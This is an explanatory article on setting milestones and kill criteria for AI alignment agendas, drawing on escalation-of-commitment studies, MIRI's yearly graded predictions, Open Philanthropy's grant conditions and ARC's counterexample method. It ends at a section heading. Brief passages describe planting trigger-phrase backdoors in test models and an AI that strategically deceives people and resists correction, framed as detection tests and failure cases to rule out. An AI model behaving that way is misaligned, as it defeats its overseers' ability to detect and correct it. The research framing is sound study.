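# Pre-committed milestones and kill criteria for alignment research agendas

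## What milestones and kill criteria are, and why to set them in advance

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. An alignment research agenda is a multi-year line of work that pursues one way to build such systems. For example, one group may try to prove mathematically that a system stays within set limits, while another tries to infer a system's aims from its internal workings. These agendas are meant to work for AI systems more capable than today's, so nobody can check directly whether an agenda works until those systems exist.

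Researchers therefore look for earlier signs. A milestone is a result, stated in advance, that would count as evidence that an agenda is working. A kill criterion is a result, or the lack of one by a set date, stated in advance as a reason to drop or cut back an agenda. Both are forms of pre-commitment, which means deciding on the test and its consequences before anyone knows the results. The loosest form is the time-box, a period fixed in advance after which the work stops or gets reviewed.

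Many of the agendas that have tried this belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit its data, so nobody has written down how the finished network works. Researchers can see every number and record every intermediate value while the model answers a question, but the values aren't labeled. So they look for patterns that match something a person can name, such as one that appears whenever the text is in French, then alter the pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Alignment researchers hope these methods could catch a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing something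 else.

### The five parts of a usable criterion

Research plans often include aims like "Our tools should give real insight into how models work within a couple of years" (an invented example, but close to real ones). That aim is too vague for anyone to show that it was missed. To turn it into a criterion, the researchers have to specify what they will observe, what threshold counts, the deadline, who judges, and what they will do depending on the result.

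Suppose an interpretability team believes its tools reveal hidden behaviour. A second group prepares ten models and secretly trains five of them to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Working only from the models' internals, the team must name the five it suspects by 30 June, and it passes if at least four are correct. The second group marks the answers. If the team fails, its director moves half the staff to other work.

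A criterion needs a threshold, a date, an independent judge and a consequence, because the team can get around it if any one of them is missing. Without a threshold, three correct names out of five may sound encouraging, even though blind guessing gets two and a half on average. Four or more is a better bar. Of the 252 ways to pick five models out of ten, 26 contain at least four of the right ones, so a team with worthless tools would pass about one time in ten. Without a date, the team can answer every failure with "not yet". If the team marks its own work, it also decides whether a near miss counts as a miss, and it has every reason to be generous. A criterion with no consequence is only a forecast, which may be worth making, but nothing happens if the team misses it.

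Finding the planted phrases is a proxy task, one that researchers can measure now and that stands in for the real goal of finding behaviour that arises by itself in training. If planted behaviour is much easier to find, a pass means less than it seems to. The team also needs a baseline, the simplest or strongest existing method, which the new method must beat on the same task. If the new method names all five models correctly, but an intern finds the same five in an afternoon by talking to the models and reading their replies, the tools work but have not yet been shown to improve on the baseline.

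### What exactly has failed

Suppose instead that the team names two of the five. The project may have failed because the code had a bug, the computing time arrived late, or the one person who understood the data left. Or the method may have failed, meaning that the team used its tool competently but could not find the planted behaviour, though another way of reading the same internals might have. Showing that the agenda has failed would take more evidence, such as several competent methods failing or repeatedly losing to baselines that ignore the internals.

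A botched project shows little about the method, and one weak method shows only a little about the agenda. Discounting failures this way is reasonable, but it also lets a defender excuse any failure by blaming the project instead of the method, or the method instead of the agenda. Sometimes the defender is right, and an outsider often cannot tell. The remedy is to write down beforehand whether a test bears on the project, the method or the agenda, and how many failures at one level would count against the next. A kill criterion for an agenda is bad if a single crashed experiment could trigger it, or if no number of failed methods could.

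### Why fix the test in advance

The case for setting milestones and kill criteria in advance is that even honest researchers can misjudge bad news about their own work. A researcher who has spent four years on an agenda has a reputation and staff tied to it, and has usually turned down other opportunities to pursue it. Most research results are ambiguous, and someone in that position will tend to interpret them favorably. When a result is clearly bad, they can redefine the goal, saying that nobody really expected the tool to work at this stage and that the aim was to learn what the obstacles were.

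Psychologists call the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing course of action escalation of commitment. The classic demonstration is Staw's (1976) *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in which 240 business students played out an investment decision. According to Ting's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, each student acted as a vice president allocating money between two divisions of a company. Half of them chose which division got $10 million, and the other half learned that a predecessor had already chosen. The chosen division then did badly for five years and needed more funding. Students who had made the original choice gave the failing division more money than those who had inherited it. The founder of a research agenda is in a similar position to the students who made the original choice, while a new funder is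 more like those who inherited it.

Sixteen years later, the same psychologist tested remedies in *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), which compared six ways of making decision makers more responsive to evidence. Participants received negative feedback on an investment and then decided how much more to put in. Pala, Vriens and Vennix reproduce the instructions in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. One group had to write out the pros and cons of every option before deciding. Another had to set minimum target levels that would lead to a change of policy if missed, which is very nearly a kill criterion. The other four instructions concerned what people had at stake. One eased their worry about justifying themselves, one described their decisions as a reliable sign of their ability, and two announced an evaluation, either of how they decided or of how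 the original investment turned out. The three most effective were setting minimum targets, easing worry, and evaluating the decision process. Listing pros and cons was not among them. This matters for research planning because most agendas get a thoughtful review with no threshold.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports similar experiments, which tested five aids for senior executives deciding whether to abandon a failing product launch. A stopping rule that the executives wrote for themselves at launch did little. Bringing in a new decision maker at the moment of choice worked best, followed closely by a stopping rule set for the executives in advance, but neither removed the bias completely. Better information barely helped. According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding's team explained this by saying that managers distort information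 to justify a commitment they have already made.

The two studies therefore disagree on whether a target that people set for themselves restrains them, and replication has not settled the question. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a page in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists a single attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's work. It failed, but it tested only the evaluation instructions, not the minimum targets. Staw's original effect has also been hard to replicate. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support in a preregistered test.

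Ting offers a reason for the mixed record. In many escalation experiments, participants don't know how close the project is to completion or what it will pay, so spending more can be a sensible way to find out. In work by Heath that she reviews, people withdrew sooner when they could track total costs and payoffs. In another study, by Boehne and Paese, people put more money into a project that was 90% complete but not into one that was 10% complete, regardless of how much they had already spent. Alignment agendas are an extreme case, since nobody can say whether one is 10% or 90% of the way there. On this reading, a milestone helps even an unbiased researcher because it gives information about progress that the work itself does not. But because people press on when they feel close to the goal, a narrowly missed milestone can also encourage them to continue.

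In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) concluded from three experiments with 3,888 participants that people trust those who persist with a failing course of action. If colleagues and donors reward such persistence, a researcher who stops loses out. Publishing a kill criterion at the start changes how stopping looks, because the researcher is then keeping a promise.

The evidence on goals that shift after the fact is stronger, and it comes from science itself. At an ordinary journal, editors decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results. In a Registered Report, a format that psychology journals have taken up, reviewers judge the question and methods, and editors commit to publishing, before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports in psychology published by November 2018 with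 a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Some of that gap may have an innocent explanation, since researchers weren't randomly assigned to a format and those who chose Registered Reports may have been testing shakier ideas. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens discuss several explanations and cautiously suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible part of it. Still, 96% is hard to believe. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the field also has notoriously low statistical power, meaning that its studies are often too small to detect real effects. Such studies should often find nothing, even when every hypothesis is true. The missing negative results presumably went unpublished or were turned into positive ones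 through selective analysis or HARKing, in which researchers fit the hypothesis to the results afterwards. Researchers do the equivalent with an agenda when they miss its goal and then decide that the goal was something else.

### What makes a milestone informative

Writing a test down in advance does not make it a good test. What matters is how much likelier a sound agenda is to pass than an unsound one, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on it. Call an agenda sound if its route would in fact lead where its researchers hope. After a missed milestone, the probability that it is sound becomes:

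P(sound | miss) = P(miss | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(miss | sound) × P(sound) + P(miss | unsound) × P(unsound)]

Suppose 50 of 100 agendas are sound, and that sound agendas reach a milestone 80% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. Then 40 sound and 10 unsound agendas would reach it, while 10 sound and 40 unsound agendas would miss it. Missing the milestone would therefore lower the probability that an agenda is sound from 50% to 20%, and reaching it would raise that probability to 80%.

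Now suppose 90% of sound agendas and 80% of unsound ones reach the milestone. Out of 50 of each, 45 sound and 40 unsound agendas reach it, so reaching it raises the estimated chance that an agenda is sound only from 50% to 53%. Missing it lowers the estimate to 33%, but only 15 of the 100 agendas miss, 5 sound and 10 unsound. A milestone of this sort, such as "publish three papers" or "release a software library", measures whether a team is busy and competent. An informative milestone is one that a sound agenda is much more likely to reach than an unsound one.

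The formula also shows that a good milestone and a good kill criterion can be different tests. The rates below are invented, and every row starts from 50%.

| Type of test | Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates well both ways | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Nearly everyone passes | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
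| Ambitious | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Bare minimum | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |

Achieving an ambitious result is strong evidence that an agenda is sound, but missing one is only weak evidence against it, because most sound agendas would miss it too. Ambitious results therefore make good milestones but unfair kill criteria. A better kill criterion is a minimum result that nearly every sound agenda would achieve. Achieving it says little in an agenda's favor, but an agenda that misses it is in serious trouble. Researchers who announce only ambitious goals give critics nothing to hold them to, because they can truthfully blame every miss on the difficulty of the goal.

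The same arithmetic applies to the levels of failure. Suppose half of all projects break down for ordinary reasons before they yield an answer, and each breakdown counts as a miss. The hit rates of 80% and 20% then fall to 40% and 10%. A hit still raises the estimate to 80%, but a miss now lowers it only to 40%. A group that wants to learn from its failures therefore needs to make sure first that its experiments run.

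Pre-commitment matters because a researcher who can reinterpret a milestone after seeing the results makes unsound agendas more likely to pass. The psychology figures show how far this can go. Suppose half the first hypotheses in those ordinary papers were false. Since 96% of all results were positive, at least 92% of the false hypotheses must have come out positive, even if every true one did too. A reader who gave a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true could then raise that to 52% at most after learning that its result was positive.

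The two rates come mostly from judgement, and a researcher's own estimate of how often unsound agendas would pass is the less trustworthy of the two. Researchers can sometimes calculate part of that rate, as with the one-in-ten chance of guessing four models right. For the rest, it makes sense to ask a critic. If the critic thinks an unsound agenda would pass 70% of the time and the researcher says 20%, they have found what they disagree about before anyone spends a year on the experiment.

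An agenda with a 20% chance of being sound may still deserve funding if the potential benefit is large and the alternatives are worse. The probability alone doesn't settle whether to continue, which is one more reason to write down what follows from a miss along with the test. Pala and colleagues object that stopping conditions fixed in advance get in the way of diagnosis. In their experiment, business students who had backed a failing supermarket strategy invested about €624,000 more on average after the bad news. Students who also received a diagram of the causes invested about €433,000, though a plain list of factors reduced investment about as much. The objection has some force against a rule that ends an agenda automatically, but much less against one that halts spending until someone outside the team has worked out which level failed. Some researchers raise a broader objection, that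 such criteria come too early for exploratory research, the work done before a field agrees on its concepts, problems or tests.

### How hard to make the target

A target is useless if every team hits it or every team misses it. Targets in between vary in difficulty, and a team can help its readers by saying how likely it thinks it is to hit its own. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, did this in a grant proposal. In *Metrics and Milestones*, CFAR's staff set six milestones, due within 6 or 12 months, and wrote that they would aim to hit all of them and expected to hit 80%, compared with about 15% without the grant.

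People state both figures less often than they should. Anyone who reads "we aim to hit all six" will take a single miss as a failure. With the 80% beside it, readers can expect about five hits, and hitting all six would be a mild surprise (it would happen about a quarter of the time if the milestones were independent). The 15% is also useful as an estimate of how often the milestones would have been met anyway, though CFAR was asking for money at the time, and a low figure made the grant look more useful.

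But the gap between 80% and 15% concerns only organisational milestones, such as financial reports no more than a month out of date and a working database of participants. Hitting them would show a funder that the money had gone into administration as promised, but almost nothing about whether the workshops made anyone reason better. The same limit applies to an alignment group's promise to hire five people and hold a conference, even if the group states its odds honestly.

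The criteria on CFAR's list also vary in how easy they are to check. Anyone could see whether the financial reports were up to date, but it is much harder to tell whether staff have "clear common knowledge" of each employee's role, another of the six. The list sets no consequence for missing either one. CFAR's staff did consult the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, on their choice of milestones.

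## MIRI's yearly graded predictions and the programme it ended in 2020

Each year from 2016 to 2019, MIRI, which advised CFAR on its milestones, published how much progress it had expected in each area of its main research agenda and how much it thought it had made. In 2017 it began a second programme, which it ran mostly in private and without public predictions, and in 2020 it gave that programme up. Both programmes ran under the same director, Nate Soares.

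### What agent foundations is about

MIRI first published its main agenda, agent foundations, in 2014. Soares wrote it with Benja Fallenstein, according to the forum notice *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*. Its aim is what Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, calls "deconfusion", which means enabling people to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. It does not aim to design a safe AI system. Soares gives the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not coherently explain why eight plus infinity is still infinity, but a student today can, because Georg Cantor and others have since worked out the concepts. Soares suspects that our ideas about "aiming" a powerful AI system at a goal are about as muddled as ideas about infinity were then.

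An AI system operating in the real world is part of that world, is much smaller than it, and has to reason about itself. Part of the confusion comes from picturing the system as a chess player, who sits outside the board and can see the whole position.

Several of the agenda's problem areas grow out of this. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that a reasoner has no time to settle. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. Decision theory, as MIRI pursued it, deals with how a system should evaluate actions it will not take, which is difficult when the system is a program whose code already determines what it will do. Vingean reflection is the problem of how a system could have good reason to trust a smarter successor whose choices it cannot predict. Two other areas are closer to everyday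 ideas of safety. Error tolerance covers systems that let people correct them after a design mistake, a property called corrigibility. Value specification covers how to get the intended goals into a system.

The agenda's main result, from 2016, concerns logical uncertainty. Bourgon (2016), writing as MIRI's chief operating officer, describes two things a good reasoner should do. It should respect known logical relations, so that the claims "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7" never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. It should also respect observed patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π it expects 3s and 8s to be equally common, although nobody has proved that they are. By early 2016 MIRI had one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, then found a single algorithm that meets both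 requirements.

Garrabrant's idea, logical induction, treats the reasoner as a market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement proves true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The traders are computer programs that must choose their trades reasonably fast. The prices satisfy Garrabrant's criterion if no such trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market priced the two claims about the computation at 60 cents each. A trader could repeatedly sell both, collecting $1.20 and owing at most $1 each time, because at most one claim can be true. If the market kept pricing "the next digit of π is an 8" at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling that too and come out ahead on average. Prices that no such trader can exploit must therefore stop making both mistakes in the long run. Garrabrant's algorithm is far too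 slow for practical use, but it matters because it shows that such a reasoner can exist. Soares presents it as a hint about what "probably" means in mathematics, not a full answer.

### Ten hits out of twenty

MIRI graded progress from 1 to 5 (limited, weak-to-modest, modest, modest-to-strong, sizable). According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), a year's grade depends on the largest single result in an area, so ten modest results earn the same 3 as one, and three "limited" years do not add up to a "modest" one. The grades are therefore ranks, and averaging them would mean little, but it is possible to count how often the prediction matched the grade.

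Soares made the predictions for 2015, 2016 and 2017, and Garrabrant took over for 2018. They also graded the results, according to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). The 2018 predictions use research areas that Garrabrant had redrawn in 2017. "Embedded world-models" absorbed logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, and "robust delegation" absorbed most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification. He added "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping a system's parts from pursuing goals of their own, and the 2018 plans have another category for everything else.

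Each cell below gives the prediction and then the grade. An overshoot is a year in which progress beat the prediction.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (2018: embedded world-models) | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | – |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | – |
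| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | – |
| Robust delegation | – | – | – | 2 → 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |
| Hits, overshoots, undershoots | 3, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |

That makes ten hits, four overshoots and six undershoots. Picking grades at random would hit about four times in twenty, so the predictions carried some information. A tougher baseline is to copy the previous year's grade. Thirteen of the predictions, from 2016 on, concern areas that already had a grade (using MIRI's regrouped 2017 grades as the starting point for 2018). MIRI hit five of the thirteen, and copying would also have hit five, though not the same five. Copying would have missed the drop in logical uncertainty from 5 to 2 in the year after the big result, which Soares predicted, but it would have been right about Vingean reflection in 2017,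 when Soares was badly wrong.

MIRI's review of 2017, MIRI (2018), shows better results than the table, with two hits and one overshoot, because it uses the new, merged areas. A merged area takes the grade of its largest result, so a good year for Vingean reflection hides a bad one for error tolerance. Regrouping all the years from 2015 to 2017 in this way removes every undershoot. MIRI warned of the effect in its 2018 plans, pointing out that several failed predictions for 2016 had cancelled out, and printed the old categories alongside the new. The 2017 review also misstates the 2016 prediction for world-models as 3, where MIRI's earlier documents have 5.

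### Vingean reflection and error tolerance

The predictions were furthest off in two areas, too low for Vingean reflection and too high for the other. By 2016 MIRI had seen no major theoretical advance in Vingean reflection since late 2012, and it decided to give the area less attention until better tools turned up. Soares predicted a grade of 1 for that year. But a better tool, logical induction, turned up in 2016 and proved surprisingly useful for "tiling" problems, which concern chains of reasoners that each trust the next (MIRI 2017). A logical inductor can hold sensible beliefs about its own beliefs without falling into paradox. Vingean reflection got a 4. Soares predicted another 1 for 2017, and it got another 4.

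A kill criterion of the form "drop any area with no major advance in three years" would have ended work on Vingean reflection just before its best year. This might not have done much harm, however, because that year's advance came from another area, after MIRI had already cut back on Vingean reflection. The episode is evidence against forecasting an area's progress from its own record alone when it shares tools with other areas.

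MIRI predicted a 3 for error tolerance in 2015 and gave itself a 1. Bourgon suggested that corrigibility might be less tractable than MIRI had thought, or might have to wait for progress elsewhere, for example in logical uncertainty. He added that recent advances had made him more optimistic. In 2016 MIRI moved half its research effort to a new agenda on systems resembling present-day machine learning, centred on error tolerance and value specification. Soares again predicted a 3, but error tolerance got another 1 and value specification fell one grade short. MIRI attributed the shortfall partly to the work being "very preliminary" and partly to the months its staff had spent writing papers, which Soares counted among the year's main mistakes.

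The difficulty of the problem, missing tools and MIRI's use of its time are all plausible explanations for the misses, though the last would be a failure of the project and not of the agenda. No one had written down beforehand how many misses would count against the agenda, so two in a row were not decisive. MIRI cut back the machine-learning agenda in 2017, explaining that it had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, and the researchers moved on to other projects. The low grades may have contributed to that judgement, but no rule connected them to it.

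### How far the scorecard was a pre-commitment

The most basic requirement for a graded prediction is that someone write it down before the result is known, and MIRI gave no sign that anyone did so for the 2015 expectations. In an August 2016 strategy post (MIRI, 2016), Soares wrote that earlier that year he had "jotted down" a summary of 2015's progress relative to his expectations. He may have remembered those expectations perfectly, but without an earlier record the year's three hits count for little.

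Soares made the 2016 predictions privately early in the year but published them only in August, in that same post. He also announced there that MIRI would soon publish a "sizable" result in logical uncertainty, using the same word as the grade he was predicting. He promised to publish earlier from then on, and he did. He recorded the 2017 predictions on 21 March and released them at the end of April. Garrabrant's predictions covered February to December 2018. So only ten of the twenty predictions were clearly made in public before the year's work. Five of those were hits, two were overshoots and three were undershoots.

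The predictions were also ambiguous. MIRI described each number as combining how likely an important result was with how large it would be, so a 2 could mean near-certain small progress, or probably nothing with a slim chance of a breakthrough. CFAR had attached odds to its milestones, which let readers judge them afterwards. If Soares had given Vingean reflection a 10% chance of a 4 or better in 2016, the result would have been a surprise but wouldn't have shown that his prediction was wrong. Two such surprises in a row would have suggested that his odds were off.

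Soares helped write the agenda, directed the institute, made most of the predictions and graded the outcomes with Garrabrant, whose results were among those under review. But they were not lenient. They recorded six undershoots, and in 2018 Garrabrant moved a result worth a 2 to the previous year because MIRI had produced it then, which left world-models with a 1.

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, reviewed some of the same work in 2016 before deciding on a grant to MIRI. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors, assessed a handful of papers and results from the preceding 18 months. Two of the papers came out of the work on dividing up logical uncertainty behind MIRI's 5 for 2015. Most reviewers found the output as a whole technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy compared it to what an intelligent,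 unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was a paper on Vingean reflection, which a reviewer called technically impressive. MIRI had given itself a 3 in that area.

The reviewers and MIRI were partly judging different things. Reviewers can see how hard a proof is, but MIRI based its grade on an insight into how a problem divides, which led Garrabrant to logical induction within a year. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the review was an uninformative test, but having discounted the reviewers' judgement in advance, MIRI still needed someone other than itself to judge its work.

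A more serious limit is that the grades rated progress on MIRI's chosen problems, not whether solving those problems would help to align AI. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers about the two separately, and they generally doubted that solving agent foundations would be crucial. They agreed strongly that it was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Even if every grade had been a 5, these doubts would have remained, because researchers can prove good theorems while working on an unsound agenda.

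MIRI's last graded predictions were for 2018. In its review of that year, MIRI (2019) explained that more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. The grades covered only published work, so the three undershoots do not distinguish slow progress from unpublished research, and MIRI asked readers not to treat them as a measure of its overall progress. It registered no predictions for 2019 because it could not foresee what it would publish.

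That reason holds for predictions about public results, but it does not explain why MIRI could not make predictions about private ones. A prediction such as "We expect a 3 in our unpublished work and think there is a 20% chance of a 5" would reveal nothing technical. MIRI could also have asked a trusted outsider to grade the private research in confidence. It did something similar in 2016, when it presented logical induction to two of Open Philanthropy's reviewers before the result was public.

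### A programme without a scorecard

By 2018 most of the private research belonged to a different programme. In its spring 2017 strategy update, MIRI said it would explore some "very preliminary" research directions and keep that work private at least until late in the year. It was concerned that publishing might help others build powerful AI sooner, and that weighing this risk for every result would take up researchers' time. MIRI planned to decide in the autumn, based on the projects' progress, how much effort to give them and whether to make some public. By November 2018 it was keeping all its research private by default.

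Soares did make the themes public. The most ambitious was to find a new foundation for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by adjusting their numbers step by step. People would understand how the new method worked from the start, so they could aim it deliberately. Other themes were to find parts of thinking that a computer could carry out transparently, and to test certain alignment problems in software. The work needed good engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician, which made hiring easier.

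Soares wrote that, for the time being, the case that the research was working rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Many at MIRI were still confident because they had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". He did not name the feats in that passage, though each would have served as a milestone. He also reported that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon.

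The public updates that followed described pace and mood. MIRI reported that its 2018 progress was "steady and significant" and matched its high expectations, but was significantly slower than it would have liked. In a December 2019 fundraising appeal from MIRI (2019), Soares wrote that the year had gone more slowly than expected, that he had hoped for exciting results sooner, and that he felt a little less confused every week. He expected better results "before too long".

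He was surely sincere, but a feeling of growing clarity is weak evidence that a research direction is sound, because people also come to understand a dead end better as they explore it.

One target did have a number and a date. At the end of 2017 MIRI set out to hire about ten new research staff within two years, and by December 2019 it had hired eight, with a ninth due in February. Spending also rose, from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019. Both were signs that the institute was growing, just as CFAR's financial reports were signs that it was well organised. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that several donors disagreed with the privacy policy or felt they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give.

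### The argument from the deadline

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the new directions had brought less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling them back. The fuller account, MIRI (2020), quotes Soares as writing that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was unsure why. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the domain might be that hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed.

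Only a flawed theory would count against the whole approach. If the domain is very hard, a correct theory could still take decades. After more than three years, the people who knew the work best could not tell which explanation was right, and many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Tests with deadlines might have narrowed this down. For example, if a small piece of the theory should have worked in code within a year and competent engineers could not get it to work, bad implementation would at least have been a less likely explanation.

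Soares's reason for stopping did not depend on the diagnosis. He argued that alignment research has a deadline, because a method that arrives after someone has built general AI comes too late for the first such systems, even if its theory is correct. So if work is going slowly enough, researchers are better off dropping it for something with a real chance of finishing in time. Trying to rescue the old programme would take time they could spend looking for a better one.

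With invented numbers, suppose the old programme has a 50% chance of resting on a correct theory and, if it does, a 10% chance of finishing in time at its present pace. Its chance of helping is 5%. If a new programme has a 20% chance of being correct and, if it is, a 40% chance of finishing in time, its chance of helping is 8%. The researcher should switch, even while believing the old theory is much more likely to be right.

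The argument is sound, but applying it requires figures for the pace and the deadline, and MIRI published neither a pace that would count as too slow nor a date for giving up. In 2017 it had said only that its staff disagreed about timelines and had, on average, moved towards earlier dates, with moderately more probability on general AI before 2035. Pace is also hard to extrapolate in such research. Vingean reflection had gone more than three years without a major advance before its grade of 4, and Soares had written in 2019 that years could pass between sizeable results. The argument also depends on having a better alternative. Soares remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, so in practice MIRI was giving up the programme to search for a better one.

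A time-box would have suited this reasoning. If MIRI had decided in 2017 to review the programme at the end of 2019 unless it had produced some named result, the review would have fallen in the same month that Soares reported the exciting results were late. The extra year cost part of the slightly more than $7.4 million that MIRI spent in 2020 on all its work and on moving staff during the pandemic. Stopping automatically would have been a harsher rule, and Soares believed at the time that better results were close. A review would only have required him to say what results he expected and by when.

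MIRI did end the programme, and the people who ended it had also started it. Studies of escalation suggest that such people are the most likely to continue. They also publicly called the programme a failure and held no fundraiser that winter, preferring to wait until their plans were firmer. It helped that MIRI had already received the year's money, including more than $4 million from Open Philanthropy.

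### What Open Philanthropy had asked to see

Open Philanthropy had stated in advance what would change its support. After the critical review in 2016 it turned down the option of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000. Several of its reasons had little to do with the papers, among them MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and its own doubts about the review. It said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year. In two years, however, it would probably reassess MIRI in depth, and to renew at that point Open Philanthropy would "likely need to see" at least one of these:

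- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the agent foundations research was relevant
- impressive results from the newer machine-learning agenda
- new positive impact of some other kind

Here the strengths and weaknesses of MIRI's scorecard are reversed. There is an independent judge, a rough date and a painful consequence, but no threshold. Nobody could say what makes a case "stronger", meeting any one of the conditions would be enough, and the last is so broad that almost any success could meet it.

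In October 2017, before two years had passed, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This was by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, according to its post *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*. Open Philanthropy attributed the change mainly to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had earlier found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI because it had since made more grants in the area.

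This roughly fits the first condition, and Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it could not yet judge the logical induction result. But one review is thin evidence, as the funder partly admitted. It would not have made such a grant to just any lab on the basis of one review, and its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. But it had become more confident that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. That is a reasonable basis for a bet, but a missed milestone could not easily overturn it.

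The reassessment was due around the autumn of 2018. Open Philanthropy made its next grant in February 2019 and increased it that November to $2.65 million over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. In its short public explanation, the funder said that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and it did not return to the 2016 conditions. MIRI kept more and more of its work private over those years. A $7.7 million grant in 2020 brought general-support grants since 2016 to about $14.6 million. The published explanations do not show that the conditions affected any of these decisions after 2017.

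### After 2020

Some staff on the 2017 programme left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. Public work on agent foundations continued. In 2020 Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, worked with Alex Appel on a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider.

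MIRI kept looking for a better technical plan through 2021 and 2022 but found none it wanted to make its main focus. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research, because its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and the public and politicians had been more receptive to their warnings than they expected. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It kept a smaller portfolio of technical research.

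MIRI (2024) reported that it had set up several new teams for its new strategy by the end of 2024. It had planned a formal fundraiser that year, its first since 2019, but found that it still had just over two years of reserves, so it waited until 2025 to open one.

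## The Alignment Research Center's counterexample test and its goal of matching sampling

MIRI spent more than three years on its private programme and ended it unsure what had gone wrong. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, uses a method meant to reject bad ideas much sooner, before anyone has built anything. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes how he thinks of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it fails. If the story holds up, he discards or changes the algorithm and repeats the process.

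### A kill criterion that needs no experiment

In Christiano's failure stories, an algorithm either produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, which he calls egregious misalignment, or costs so much more than ordinary training that developers would not use it. One plausible story of either kind rules the algorithm out.

Christiano needs no experiment because he wants an algorithm that works no matter what large neural networks learn or how they behave in unfamiliar situations. Whether a training method will produce a deceptive AI depends on those facts, and nobody can measure them in systems that do not exist yet. A single possible case in which the algorithm fails is therefore a counterexample, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd. Thinking of one failure is often easier than working out how an algorithm will behave in practice, so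 he can get through ideas quickly. He can also use toy cases that look nothing like a real system, since the algorithm has to work there too.

Christiano requires only that a failure story be plausible, and he sets that bar low. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how compelling a story had to be, he answered that it is "basically plausible until proven implausible". Some stories are ruled out. In one, an AI predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms, in terms that people could not connect to ordinary objects. This was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. Christiano then replaced the atoms with a coarser model that was still alien to people, and the problem returned. The algorithm he was testing, which tries to find models of the world that people can understand, again needed improving or replacing.

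### The diamond in the vault

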